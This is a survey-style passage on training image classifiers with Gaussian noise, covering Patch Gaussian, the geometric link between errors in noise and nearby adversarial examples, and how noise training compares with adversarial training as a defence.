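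The size of the network relative to the data can also determine whether noise raises or lowers accuracy. In *Regularisation in neural networks*, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) relate noise injection to double descent, the finding that test error can rise as a network grows towards the size at which it just fits its training set, and then fall as the network grows further. Near that size, additional training data can make a network worse. Opperman and colleagues see a possible conflict with noise injection, since noisy copies work like additional data. They say researchers still need to find out how much augmentation suits a given architecture.

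Their survey also includes a controlled comparison of nine regularisers on ten datasets, five of images and five of tabular data. They trained every combination 15 times and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance missed cases against false alarms. No method helped on all the datasets. A penalty on the squared weights, which is what input noise amounts to in a linear model, significantly improved the score on one dataset, a tabular one. SMOTE, which creates new table rows by interpolating between existing ones, changed the average score by less than 0.01 on each of the four datasets they tested it on.

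The comparison added noise to the weights but not to the inputs. Weight noise never helped, and on CIFAR-10 the F1 score fell from 0.740 to 0.033. On CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, the noisy networks scored higher than the baseline early in training before dropping off. The fall in F1 therefore reflects large disturbances late in training and is poor evidence about input noise on image or tabular data.

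The effect of noise on clean accuracy probably also depends on which other augmentations are used. Koistinen and Holmström compared noise with plain training, so noise was their only augmentation. Most of the deep-learning baselines in this section include random flips and crops, which produce realistic new images, so noise has to improve on a network that already trains on many versions of each image. No experiment described here removed the flips and crops to measure their influence.

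### Patch Gaussian

Lopes and colleagues proposed Patch Gaussian to keep the robustness that noise brings without losing clean accuracy. They started by comparing Gaussian noise with Cutout, an augmentation that sets a random square of the image to a constant colour. Cutout improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not robustness to noise, while Gaussian noise did the reverse. Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside a random square of each training image.

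1. Pick a random pixel as the centre of a square W pixels wide, and cut off any part that extends beyond the image.
2. Draw σ uniformly between zero and a maximum.
3. Make a copy of the image, add noise of strength σ to every pixel of the copy, and clip the values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Replace the pixels inside the square with those of the noisy copy, and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

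If the noisy square covers the whole image, the method is the same as ordinary noise training. If the square is small and the noise very strong, the noise destroys everything inside the square, much as Cutout does. The best settings lay between these extremes. They had a maximum σ of 1.0, ten times the maximum that Lopes and colleagues selected for noise on the whole image. On CIFAR-10 they used W = 25 for the Wide ResNet. Because the centre can lie near an edge, this square covers about 40% of a 32 × 32 image on average. The rest of the image keeps its fine detail, so the method gives the network clean and noisy pixels within one image, much as Rusak and colleagues' recipe gives it clean and noisy images within one batch.

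The results below give clean accuracy and corruption error. Corruption error (lower is better) is relative to training with flips and crops alone, with the ResNet-50 as the reference for both ImageNet networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet: clean | Corruption error | ImageNet, ResNet-50: clean | Corruption error | ImageNet, ResNet-200: clean | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
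| Flips and crops only | 96.2% | 1.000 | 76.4% | 1.000 | 78.6% | 0.881 |
| Cutout | 96.8% | 1.265 | 76.2% | 1.007 | 78.6% | 0.874 |
| Noise on the whole image | 94.1% | 0.887 | 75.6% | 0.898 | 78.7% | 0.795 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 76.0% | 0.872 | 78.7% | 0.736 |

Patch Gaussian beat Gaussian noise applied to the whole image in all three networks on corrupted data, and in two of them on clean data. On CIFAR-10 it beat the baseline on clean images by 0.4 points. The paper's title says "without sacrificing accuracy", but the ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points. Lopes and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy improves only for networks that are large relative to their dataset, and they place the ResNet-200 in that group, though its gain was only 0.1 points. They also used the test images to check that clean accuracy met their minimum, which makes the clean figures slightly optimistic.

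Part of the gain on corrupted images comes from the noise corruptions in the benchmark. Without them, Patch Gaussian still clearly improved the corruption error on CIFAR-10, to 0.858, but only by 3% for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, to 0.969.

Patch Gaussian also combined well with AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of image transformations. A ResNet-50 trained with AutoAugment for 180 epochs scored 77.0% on clean ImageNet images, and adding Patch Gaussian raised this to 77.3%. It also lowered the corruption error from 0.855 to 0.779.

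The difference between Patch Gaussian and noise on the whole image was larger in object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. Lopes and colleagues trained a detector on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, and measured its mean average precision. On clean images, the baseline scored 33.2, noise on the whole image 29.3 and Patch Gaussian 34.2. On images with noise of σ = 0.25, the baseline fell to 11.6, while both noise methods scored 26.1.

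Later methods have outperformed Patch Gaussian. AugMix, which appeared later in 2019, blends several randomly transformed versions of an image with the original. On ImageNet, it made fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images than a version of Patch Gaussian that uses uniform noise. The comparison used uniform noise because Gaussian noise is among the test corruptions.

Kireev and colleagues later compared AugMix with ordinary noise training, but not with Patch Gaussian. They used AugMix with an extra loss term that rewards consistent predictions across different versions of the same image. On ImageNet-100, AugMix scored 88.4% on clean images and 59.3% on corrupted ones, while training with noise on half of each batch scored 83.8% and 55.2%. AugMix's clean accuracy was also 1.8 points higher than that of standard training.

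## How errors in random noise relate to nearby adversarial examples

A classifier can label a clean image correctly but mislabel one in a hundred noisy copies of it, as well as an altered copy that looks identical to the original. If its decision boundary (the surface where its answer changes from one class to another) is flat, the error rate on noisy copies determines the size of the smallest change that causes an error. Trained networks roughly follow this rule, with some clear exceptions.

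### The half-space formula

The boundary of a linear classifier with two classes is a plane. Let D be the distance from a correctly classified image x₀ to this plane, and let w be the unit vector pointing from x₀ straight towards it. If noise never changes the correct label, the error set is the half-space beyond the plane.

Gaussian noise δ moves the image towards the plane by w·δ. As along any fixed direction, this movement is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noisy image is an error when w·δ exceeds D. The error rate in noise, μ, is therefore the probability that a standard normal number exceeds D/σ:

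μ = Φ(−D/σ)

Here Φ is again the normal distribution function. Solving for D gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 0.01 under that noise, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far. Only the distance to the noisy copy depends on the number of dimensions.

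The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as errors in noise become rarer.

| Error rate in noise | Nearest error at σ = 0.1 | Nearest error at σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 1.24 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 1.90 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Pushing the nearest error out to a distance of 0.5 thus requires an error rate of about 3 in 10 million at σ = 0.1, and checking that rate would take millions of noisy copies of each image. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, a distance of 5, which people can hardly see on ImageNet, requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. A network that resists every change this small must therefore make almost no errors in heavy noise, unless its decision boundary is far from flat.

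### Random directions and curved boundaries

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) examines how far an image must move in a random direction before the classifier's answer changes. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, a random direction in d dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√d along w. The image must therefore move about √d times the distance to the nearest error, which is about 55 times that distance for CIFAR-10.

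They also studied a case between random noise and a full attack, in which an attacker chooses the most harmful change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The best direction in that subspace has a component of about √(m/d) along w, so the nearest error in the subspace is about √(d/m) times as far away as the nearest error overall. If the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only 10, and the change may still be too small to see. In one demonstration, the subspace was spanned by images of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. A faint combination of them changed a network's answer without visibly changing the picture.

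Fawzi and colleagues proved that the rule still holds, up to constant factors, if the boundary between each pair of classes is only slightly curved. They measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides, each as large as possible without crossing it. The smallest of these balls must have a radius of at least 5D·d/m. For an image 0.2 from the boundary and a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, that means a radius of at least 100. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55 apart, so the theorem covers only boundaries that are almost flat on the scale of the whole image space. The condition is far stricter for a single random direction.

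Their experiments support the rule beyond the range the theorem clearly covers. They tested small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones on ImageNet, with 1000 images each. In subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions, the nearest errors they found were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times as far away as predicted. Because curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries instead. These looked nearly flat, except where the regions of several classes met.

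Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to Gaussian noise at a fixed error rate. They assumed only that the boundary near an image lies between two parallel planes, which allows for the kinks in ReLU networks. They tested VGG-19 on 30,000 ImageNet images with noise confined to the lightest pixels, at an error rate of 15%. They predicted that the noise would be between ½√d and 2√d times as long as the distance to the nearest error. The half-space formula gives 0.97√d for ordinary Gaussian noise.

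Most images roughly fitted this range, but the ratio could exceed the upper limit for images with many white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the boundary's direction is not random with respect to them. If a network's output depends little on the background, noise there does less harm than the theory predicts.

Inputs can lie close to the decision boundary even in an untrained network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights usually have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d of an input x with d dimensions, the same scale as for a random linear classifier. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, whose ℓ2 norm is about 28, that distance is about 0.5. A single gradient step is enough to find such an example. The proof requires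 a fixed number of layers and widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next.

### Measurements on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on three CIFAR-10 networks, one each with standard, adversarial and noise training, and on two ImageNet Inception v3 networks, one trained on clean images and one with noise. For each test image, they estimated the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest the clean image. The formula predicts that this error lies 2.33σ from the clean image.

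Most results were close to the prediction. Adversarial training and noise training both increased σ and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training increased σ more and adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted.

The agreement is approximate. Each plotted point is the median over 50 images, which hides some of the variation between them. The search also stopped at a distance of 1. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

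Ford and colleagues examined the decision boundary more directly by plotting two-dimensional slices of input space, each passing through a clean image, an error from random noise and an error found by PGD. In their two main examples, both errors lay in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge.

In the CIFAR-10 example, at σ = 0.04, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog". PGD found a "frog" error at a distance of 0.159, and the paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081. The formula gives 0.115 for a rate of 0.21%, and 0.081 would fit a rate of 2.1%, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong. With either figure, the error PGD found was farther away than predicted.

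In the ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies (σ = 0.08) of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to target any wrong class found a much closer error, labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024. If the "indri" region were a half-space, 38% of the noisy copies would land in it. The paper does not report how many did, so this error cannot be used to test the formula.

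Another CIFAR-10 example gives stronger support. At σ = 0.05, the error rate was about 1.7%. The formula then predicts an error at a distance of 0.11 from the clean image, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the random errors around this image. Each one typically lies about 2.8 away, but their average was only 0.33 away and was still an error. Errors that filled a half-space would give this result, because the average of points beyond a plane is also beyond it, while their components parallel to the plane mostly cancel.

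Some slices look less like a half-space. In a slice through the clean image and two random errors, the boundary does not come near the clean image. This is consistent with the formula, because each random error is displaced towards the plane by only about 0.12 of its length of 2.8, so a slice through two of them should meet the plane about 1.7 from the clean image. In another slice, the PGD error and the random error belonged to different classes, and the picture was more complicated. With many classes, the error set has several pieces, and one plane cannot describe them all.

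### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The half-space formula applies only when the boundary is flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, holds without any assumption about the classifier. It is related to the result that, of all shapes in the plane with a given area, a disc has the shortest perimeter. In the Gaussian version, probability replaces area. Of all sets that a Gaussian sample hits with a given probability, half-spaces have the least probability just outside them.

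Let E be any error set, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy x of the image x₀, drawn from N(x₀, σ²I), falls in E. For any distance r,

P[ x lies within r of E ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

If μ is below one half, setting r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side one half. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when E is a half-space. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, at least half of all noisy copies lie within about 0.23 of an error, and more than 99% lie within 0.5.

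The bound has the same form as the half-space formula but measures distance from the noisy copies, whereas attacks usually start from the clean image. These distances can be very different. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside this ball. A typical noisy copy is then only about 0.16 from an error, in line with the theorem, while the clean image is 5.71 from one. Errors in noise therefore do not prove that the clean image has a nearby adversarial example without further evidence about the shape of the boundary.

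Ford and colleagues compared the same five networks with the isoperimetric bound. For each test image, they drew 1000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD from each, and took the median distance to an error. All five networks were close to the bound, so they could increase this distance much only by making fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues therefore attribute most of adversarial training's gain in this distance on CIFAR-10 to lower error rates in noise.

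"Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise" suggests using noise to check proposed defences. It reports tests of several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing, which other researchers had already shown to work only by hiding useful gradients from the attack. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### The MNIST exception

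The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small ℓ∞ changes but does worse than a standard network on most kinds of random noise.

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3, along the data's 100 main directions | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Pepper noise (random black pixels) | 81.4% | 27.5% |
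| Random small shifts of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. Almost every MNIST pixel is close to black or white, so a network can first round each one to 0 or 1. A threshold at 0.5 removes any change smaller than 0.5 to a black or white pixel, however many pixels change at once. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels over that threshold, and rounding turns them fully white. The resulting decision boundary is far from flat, so the half-space formula does not apply. Thresholding is much less useful on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because photographs contain many intermediate brightness values.

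### Objections and refinements

Some theorems link errors to adversarial examples near clean data, but they apply to simplified distributions. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves that for data on a high-dimensional sphere, any model's error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error. The trained networks in its experiments came close to that limit. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to bound the robustness of any classifier. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such results, which require the classifier to make some errors, from limits that the geometry of the problem sets for every classifier. It places Ford and colleagues' argument in the first group, so that argument does not rule out a robust classifier that makes practically no errors in noise.

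Real images may not be distributed like these examples. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) notes that the standard Gaussian inequality covers only a very restrictive setting, and extends it to Gaussians whose spread varies by direction and to other distances, including ℓ∞. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, the data must be concentrated, meaning that much of their probability lies in regions of tiny volume.

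The isoperimetric limit on noisy images need not carry over to clean ones, because Gaussian noise spreads out in every direction and photographs may not. A robust classifier needs a margin of width ε around most of the data. In high dimensions, removing that margin from a region leaves very little volume, and most of the data must lie in what remains. For example, reducing the radius of a ball from 1 to 0.9 in 3072 dimensions divides its volume by about 10¹⁴⁰. Photographs could well be concentrated to this degree, since nearly all random pixel patterns look like static.

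*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found that adversarial examples differ from ordinary test errors. The study used an artificial visual task with a known true class boundary and approximately unlimited training data. Test errors lay mostly near the true boundary, on images that people also find harder, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, often on easy images. Restricting the attack to images that the task could produce cut adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. These results fit Ford and colleagues' account if "test error" means error in noise, since noise also takes images outside the set that the task produces. They do not support the idea that adversarial examples follow from errors on clean images.

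Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. They trained a ResNet-18 on a subset of ImageNet with ten kinds of common perturbation, including Gaussian noise. The network kept 96% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 81% for a standard network, but white-box PGD attacks still reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

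Those attacks were far too strong to show the gain that the half-space formula predicts. They changed pixel values by 0.005 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 224 × 224 image, a single-step attack of that size has an ℓ2 length of about 2 to 19, so moving the nearest error from, say, 0.2 to 0.5 would not change the outcome. There was a clear link in the other direction for Gaussian noise, in which adversarially trained networks kept 91–96% of their clean accuracy. Their average over all ten changes stayed at about 85% because gains on noise and blur offset losses on contrast and other changes.

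The formula also explains why robustness to noise is much easier to achieve than robustness to attack. At σ = 0.1, increasing the distance to the nearest error from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the error rate in noise from 16% to 0.13%, but an attacker who can move the image by 0.5 succeeds in both cases. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats correctness on most perturbations as a separate goal. It proves that, in certain high-dimensional settings, a classifier can meet this goal and still match the best possible clean accuracy, which is not true of classifiers that must resist every perturbation.

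Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry in *PRBench*, a comparison of 229 models on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved accuracy under both random perturbations and attack, and in most cases it did better on both than methods designed for random perturbations. Those methods, which include training with Gaussian noise, had higher clean accuracy but gave much less protection against attack.

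## What noise training achieves against adversarial attacks

Noise training makes a classifier somewhat harder to attack, but much less so than adversarial training does. The half-space formula predicts this gain, because a network that makes fewer errors in noise should have its nearest error farther from the input. The first papers on adversarial examples in deep networks showed that random noise is much weaker than a deliberate attack, but researchers still proposed noise training as a defence, partly because it adds little computation.

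### The first tests

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) compared adversarial changes with Gaussian noise on MNIST, measuring both by their root mean square over the pixels, which for Gaussian noise is σ. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise with σ = 1 left accuracy at 51% even though it made the digits hardly readable.

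*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. It also described the usual random deformations of training images as inefficient, because they come from the same distribution throughout training and don't adapt to the network's current errors. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found that the pockets are not isolated points, and that random noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change to push an image out of one.

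Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested noise as a defence. They introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses a single gradient computation to change every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a network with ordinary training got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. Training on FGSM examples cut this error to 17.9%. As controls, they trained the same kind of network on images with random noise and tested it on FGSM examples. Adding or subtracting ε at random for each pixel gave an error of 86.2%, and uniform noise between −ε and ε gave 90.4%. Neither kind of noise was Gaussian, but the first has the same variance as Gaussian noise with σ = ε.

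Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested Gaussian noise by measuring how large a change an attack needed to fool small MNIST networks on nearly every image. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, the average change was 0.087 on the scale that Szegedy and colleagues used. Training with input noise of σ = 0.1 raised it to 0.095, a gain of 9%. A layer-by-layer version of the gradient penalty raised it to 0.102, and the penalty and noise together to 0.108. The clean error rose from 1.6% to 1.8% with noise and to 2.2% with both.

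### Why random noise is a weak substitute for an attack

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference between adversarial and random perturbations with a linear score, w·x. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε changes each coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Every change then pushes the score the same way, for a total shift of ε Σ|wᵢ|. Random noise raises the score through some coordinates and lowers it through others, so most of the effect cancels.

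The size of the difference is easy to calculate if the d weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average absolute weight is then s√(2/π), or about 0.8s, so the attack moves the score by about εds√(2/π). Gaussian noise with σ = ε moves it by a random amount with standard deviation ε‖w‖, which is about εs√d. The ratio is

εds√(2/π) / (εs√d) = √(2d/π)

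For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3072, the attack moves the score about 44 times as far as the noise typically does, and for a 224 × 224 colour image about 310 times as far. For other weights the ratio is Σ|wᵢ|/‖w‖, which ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all the weights have the same size.

This also makes noise an inefficient way to train against attacks. Take s = 0.1 and ε = σ = 8/255, and suppose a logistic classifier gives a CIFAR-10 image's correct class a probability of 0.9. The noise typically moves the score by 0.17 and, by the small-noise formula, adds about 0.001 to the average loss. The attack moves the score by 7.7 and adds about 5.4 to the loss. Training on the noisy copies therefore changes the weights very little compared with training on the attacked copy. Goodfellow and colleagues called zero-mean noise "very inefficient" for this reason, and pointed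 out that it often lowers the loss. They described adversarial training as a search for the hardest examples among the noisy ones.

Stronger noise can partly make up the difference, but the level required is impractical. To withstand every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, the linear classifier above needs its boundary at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.39 from the image. By the half-space formula, a boundary at that distance gives a 1% error rate in noise with σ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network had already fallen to 62.2% at σ = 0.25.

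### Noise training as a proposed defence

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat made the main case for noise as a defence in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions, usually one per image, and leaves it open to attack from the others. Gaussian noise covers many directions, doesn't require choosing an attack to train against, and adds almost no computation. They also argued that training with noise teaches the network to lower its confidence gradually as the input moves away from a training image.

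The argument about confidence does not follow from their objective. That objective is ordinary noise training, in which every noisy copy keeps its full label however far the noise moves it. In the kernel formula, the ideal network's confidence falls only where noisy copies from different classes overlap, and they hardly overlap at the noise levels normally used for photographs.

Their experiments used small convolutional networks, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST, σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and ten noisy copies of each image. On MNIST, they used a weak attack, enlarging an FGSM change step by step until the network's prediction changed. Noise training more than doubled the average change required, measured relative to the image's norm, from 0.202 without a defence to 0.440. FGSM adversarial training raised it to 0.226.

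On CIFAR-10, they also computed adversarial examples on a separate, undefended network and transferred them to the defended ones. The table gives accuracy on these images. DeepFool and C&W search for the smallest change that fools a network, and JSMA changes one pixel at a time.

| Training | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | DeepFool | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.6% | 57.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 77.8% |
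| FGSM adversarial training | 51.9% | 63.3% | 71.2% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 60.0% | 71.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 76.6% |

Zantedeschi and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently make the model more robust than the other defences do. Noise training outperforms FGSM adversarial training in every column, but it does slightly worse than no defence in the last three. Very small input changes tailored to one network often fail to fool another, so those columns probably reflect clean accuracy more than robustness. The comparison also lacks a strong form of adversarial training, such as the PGD version Mądry and colleagues published the same year.

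IBM then included the method in its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. Nicolae, Rawat and Zantedeschi, who proposed the method, all contributed to the toolbox, Zantedeschi during an internship. Nicolae and colleagues describe the method as independent of the attack strategy. The library made noise training a convenient baseline for later studies, but inclusion is weak evidence of how well a defence works. The library also contains JPEG compression and total variance minimisation, which smooths an image before classification, and both fail against well-designed attacks.

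### Accuracy under white-box attack

Rusak and colleagues tested their noise-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with stronger attacks, mainly to check that noise training had not made it easier to fool. They used 200 iterations of PGD for the ℓ∞ limit and 200 of a similar attack, DDN, for the ℓ2 limit. Increasing the iterations from 100 to 200 made no significant difference, which suggests that the attacks had found most of the errors they could.

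| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Noise on half of each batch (σ = 0.5) | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training raised accuracy by 8 points under the ℓ2 attack and 10 under the ℓ∞ attack, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, but the resulting network kept about 96% of its clean accuracy under both attacks. The noise-trained network kept 65% under the ℓ2 attack and 37% under the ℓ∞ attack.

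These attacks are tiny. A change of 0.001 is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Applied to every pixel, it can still reach an ℓ2 length of 0.39, more than three times the limit in the ℓ2 test, which probably explains why it did more damage. The advantage of noise training disappears against larger attacks, as it did in the tests by Laugros and colleagues.

Noise training helped more on MNIST. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, it raised their classifier's accuracy from 73.2% to 89.2% under an ℓ2 attack of size 1.5, and from 55.8% to 73.6% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 99.1% to 99.3%. Heavy noise hides less of a digit than of a photograph, so a network can still learn to recognise the digit.

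Ford and colleagues found the same ordering on CIFAR-10 using PGD with 100 steps. Noise training moderately improved robustness to small ℓp changes, and adversarial training improved it more. They took this as evidence of the link between errors in noise and adversarial examples, and did not recommend noise as a defence. On ImageNet they could compare noise training only with standard training, because no robust adversarially trained model was publicly available. The later PRBench comparison is consistent with this ordering.

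### Why the attack has to fit the defence

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) shows that testing with weak attacks can greatly overstate robustness. An ImageNet network trained on one-step adversarial examples had 74.5% accuracy against one-step attacks that changed pixels by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, but 3.0% against an iterative attack with the same limit. A network with standard training had 1.8% accuracy against the iterative attack. In the paper's experiments, training on iterative adversarial examples gave no benefit.

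Attacking only part of the system can also give a misleading result. Gu and Rigazio trained a separate network to remove Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 from digits, and put it in front of a classifier. It cut the classifier's error on existing adversarial examples from 99.9% to 4.9%. But when they attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network, smaller changes were enough to fool it than were needed to fool the classifier alone. For a similar denoiser trained on adversarial examples, the required change fell from 0.087 to 0.051.

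Some defences also remove the gradient that an attack follows. For example, rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels makes the output constant under very small changes to the input. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to move in, but the model still misclassifies some nearby inputs. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can find them by ignoring the rounding when it computes the gradient. If the defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

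Noise training alone does not hide a network's gradients, because the trained network is an ordinary one. PGD with enough steps is therefore a reasonable test of it. This does not hold for one variant from Zantedeschi and colleagues, which combined noise with units whose output is capped at 1, because the gradient through a unit is zero above that point.

Measuring accuracy in random noise is a quick way to check a defence without using gradients. If a defence moves errors away from clean images, the half-space formula implies that the network should also make fewer errors in noise. If the defence only hides gradients, the error set stays where it was and accuracy in noise does not improve. In Ford and colleagues' tests, a noise-trained network passed this check, while all the ImageNet defences that only hid gradients failed it. Those defences included JPEG compression, random resizing, reducing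 the number of brightness levels, total variance minimisation and a network trained to remove adversarial changes.

Testing a defence on noisy images can give the wrong answer in both directions. It would wrongly reject the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which does badly in noise. Noise-trained networks pass easily because they were trained on noisy images, yet PGD still fools them. For photographs, a poor result in noise is a good reason to doubt a new defence, but a defence that does well still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

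### Tying clean and noisy outputs together

Another family of methods adds a term to the loss that rewards the network for giving similar outputs on related inputs. In stability training, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2016, the related inputs are an image and a noisy copy of it. The objective for one image is

L(θ, x, y) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much two such lists differ, with zero meaning they are equal. Only the clean image has a label. λ sets the weight of the second term.

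For small noise, the second term is close to the penalty that noise training imposes. Its average over δ is approximately ½σ²Tr(JᵀHJ), in the notation used earlier for noise in hidden layers. The curvature term drops out because the divergence is at its minimum when the two outputs agree. In practice, the main difference is that raising λ strengthens the penalty without a larger σ. The method was designed for everyday distortions, and Rusak and colleagues cite later work in which it improved robustness to a range of them. Because its small-noise penalty is about the same, there is little reason to expect it to protect much better against attacks than noise training does.

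*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) applied a similar idea directly to attacks. Its main method penalises differences between the logits of a clean image and those of its adversarial version. Two variants need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, even if they belong to different classes, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The paper presented both as competitive defences that require much less computation.

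It is strange that training a network to give similar outputs for a frog and a truck should help. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that even adversarial logit pairing works mainly by shrinking the logits, much as logit squeezing does. But small logits alone cannot make a network robust, because dividing every logit by ten changes none of the network's answers and so leaves every adversarial example in place. In the linear approximation, the distance to the nearest error is the gap between the top two logits divided by the size of that gap's gradient. Rescaling changes both by the same factor, so the distance stays the same.

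*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) found that logit squeezing gave good robustness when networks were trained with Gaussian noise, but made them less robust without it. Adding noise shrank the gradients and widened the gap between logits, and both changes increase the estimated distance to the decision boundary.

Most of these results failed under stronger attacks. In 2018, Marius Mosbach and colleagues found that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing made it harder for gradient-based attacks to find adversarial examples but provided no robustness. Rusak and colleagues note that later work also found no increase in robustness from adversarial logit pairing. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the criticism that the method's training departs from the worst-case objective of adversarial training by including clean images and targeted attacks.

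### Leaving the noise on during the attack

Some defences add noise to inputs when the network is in use, and noise training then keeps accuracy acceptable. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) addresses attackers who cannot see the network's parameters and instead estimate the gradient from its outputs on many slightly different images. Adding fresh noise to each submitted image obscures the small output differences these attackers rely on. The noise also lowers accuracy for other users, so the paper first fine-tunes the network with Gaussian noise, which keeps accuracy on unattacked images high under stronger noise. An attacker can still submit the same image repeatedly and average the outputs. A hundred repeats cut the random error to a tenth, so the defence increases the number of queries an attack needs but does not rule attacks out.

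In the most recent comparison, *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) used IBM's toolbox to add Gaussian noise to every input in both training and testing, and compared this with noise inside the network. Their main experiments used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothes), and they report similar results for a vision transformer and for CIFAR-10.

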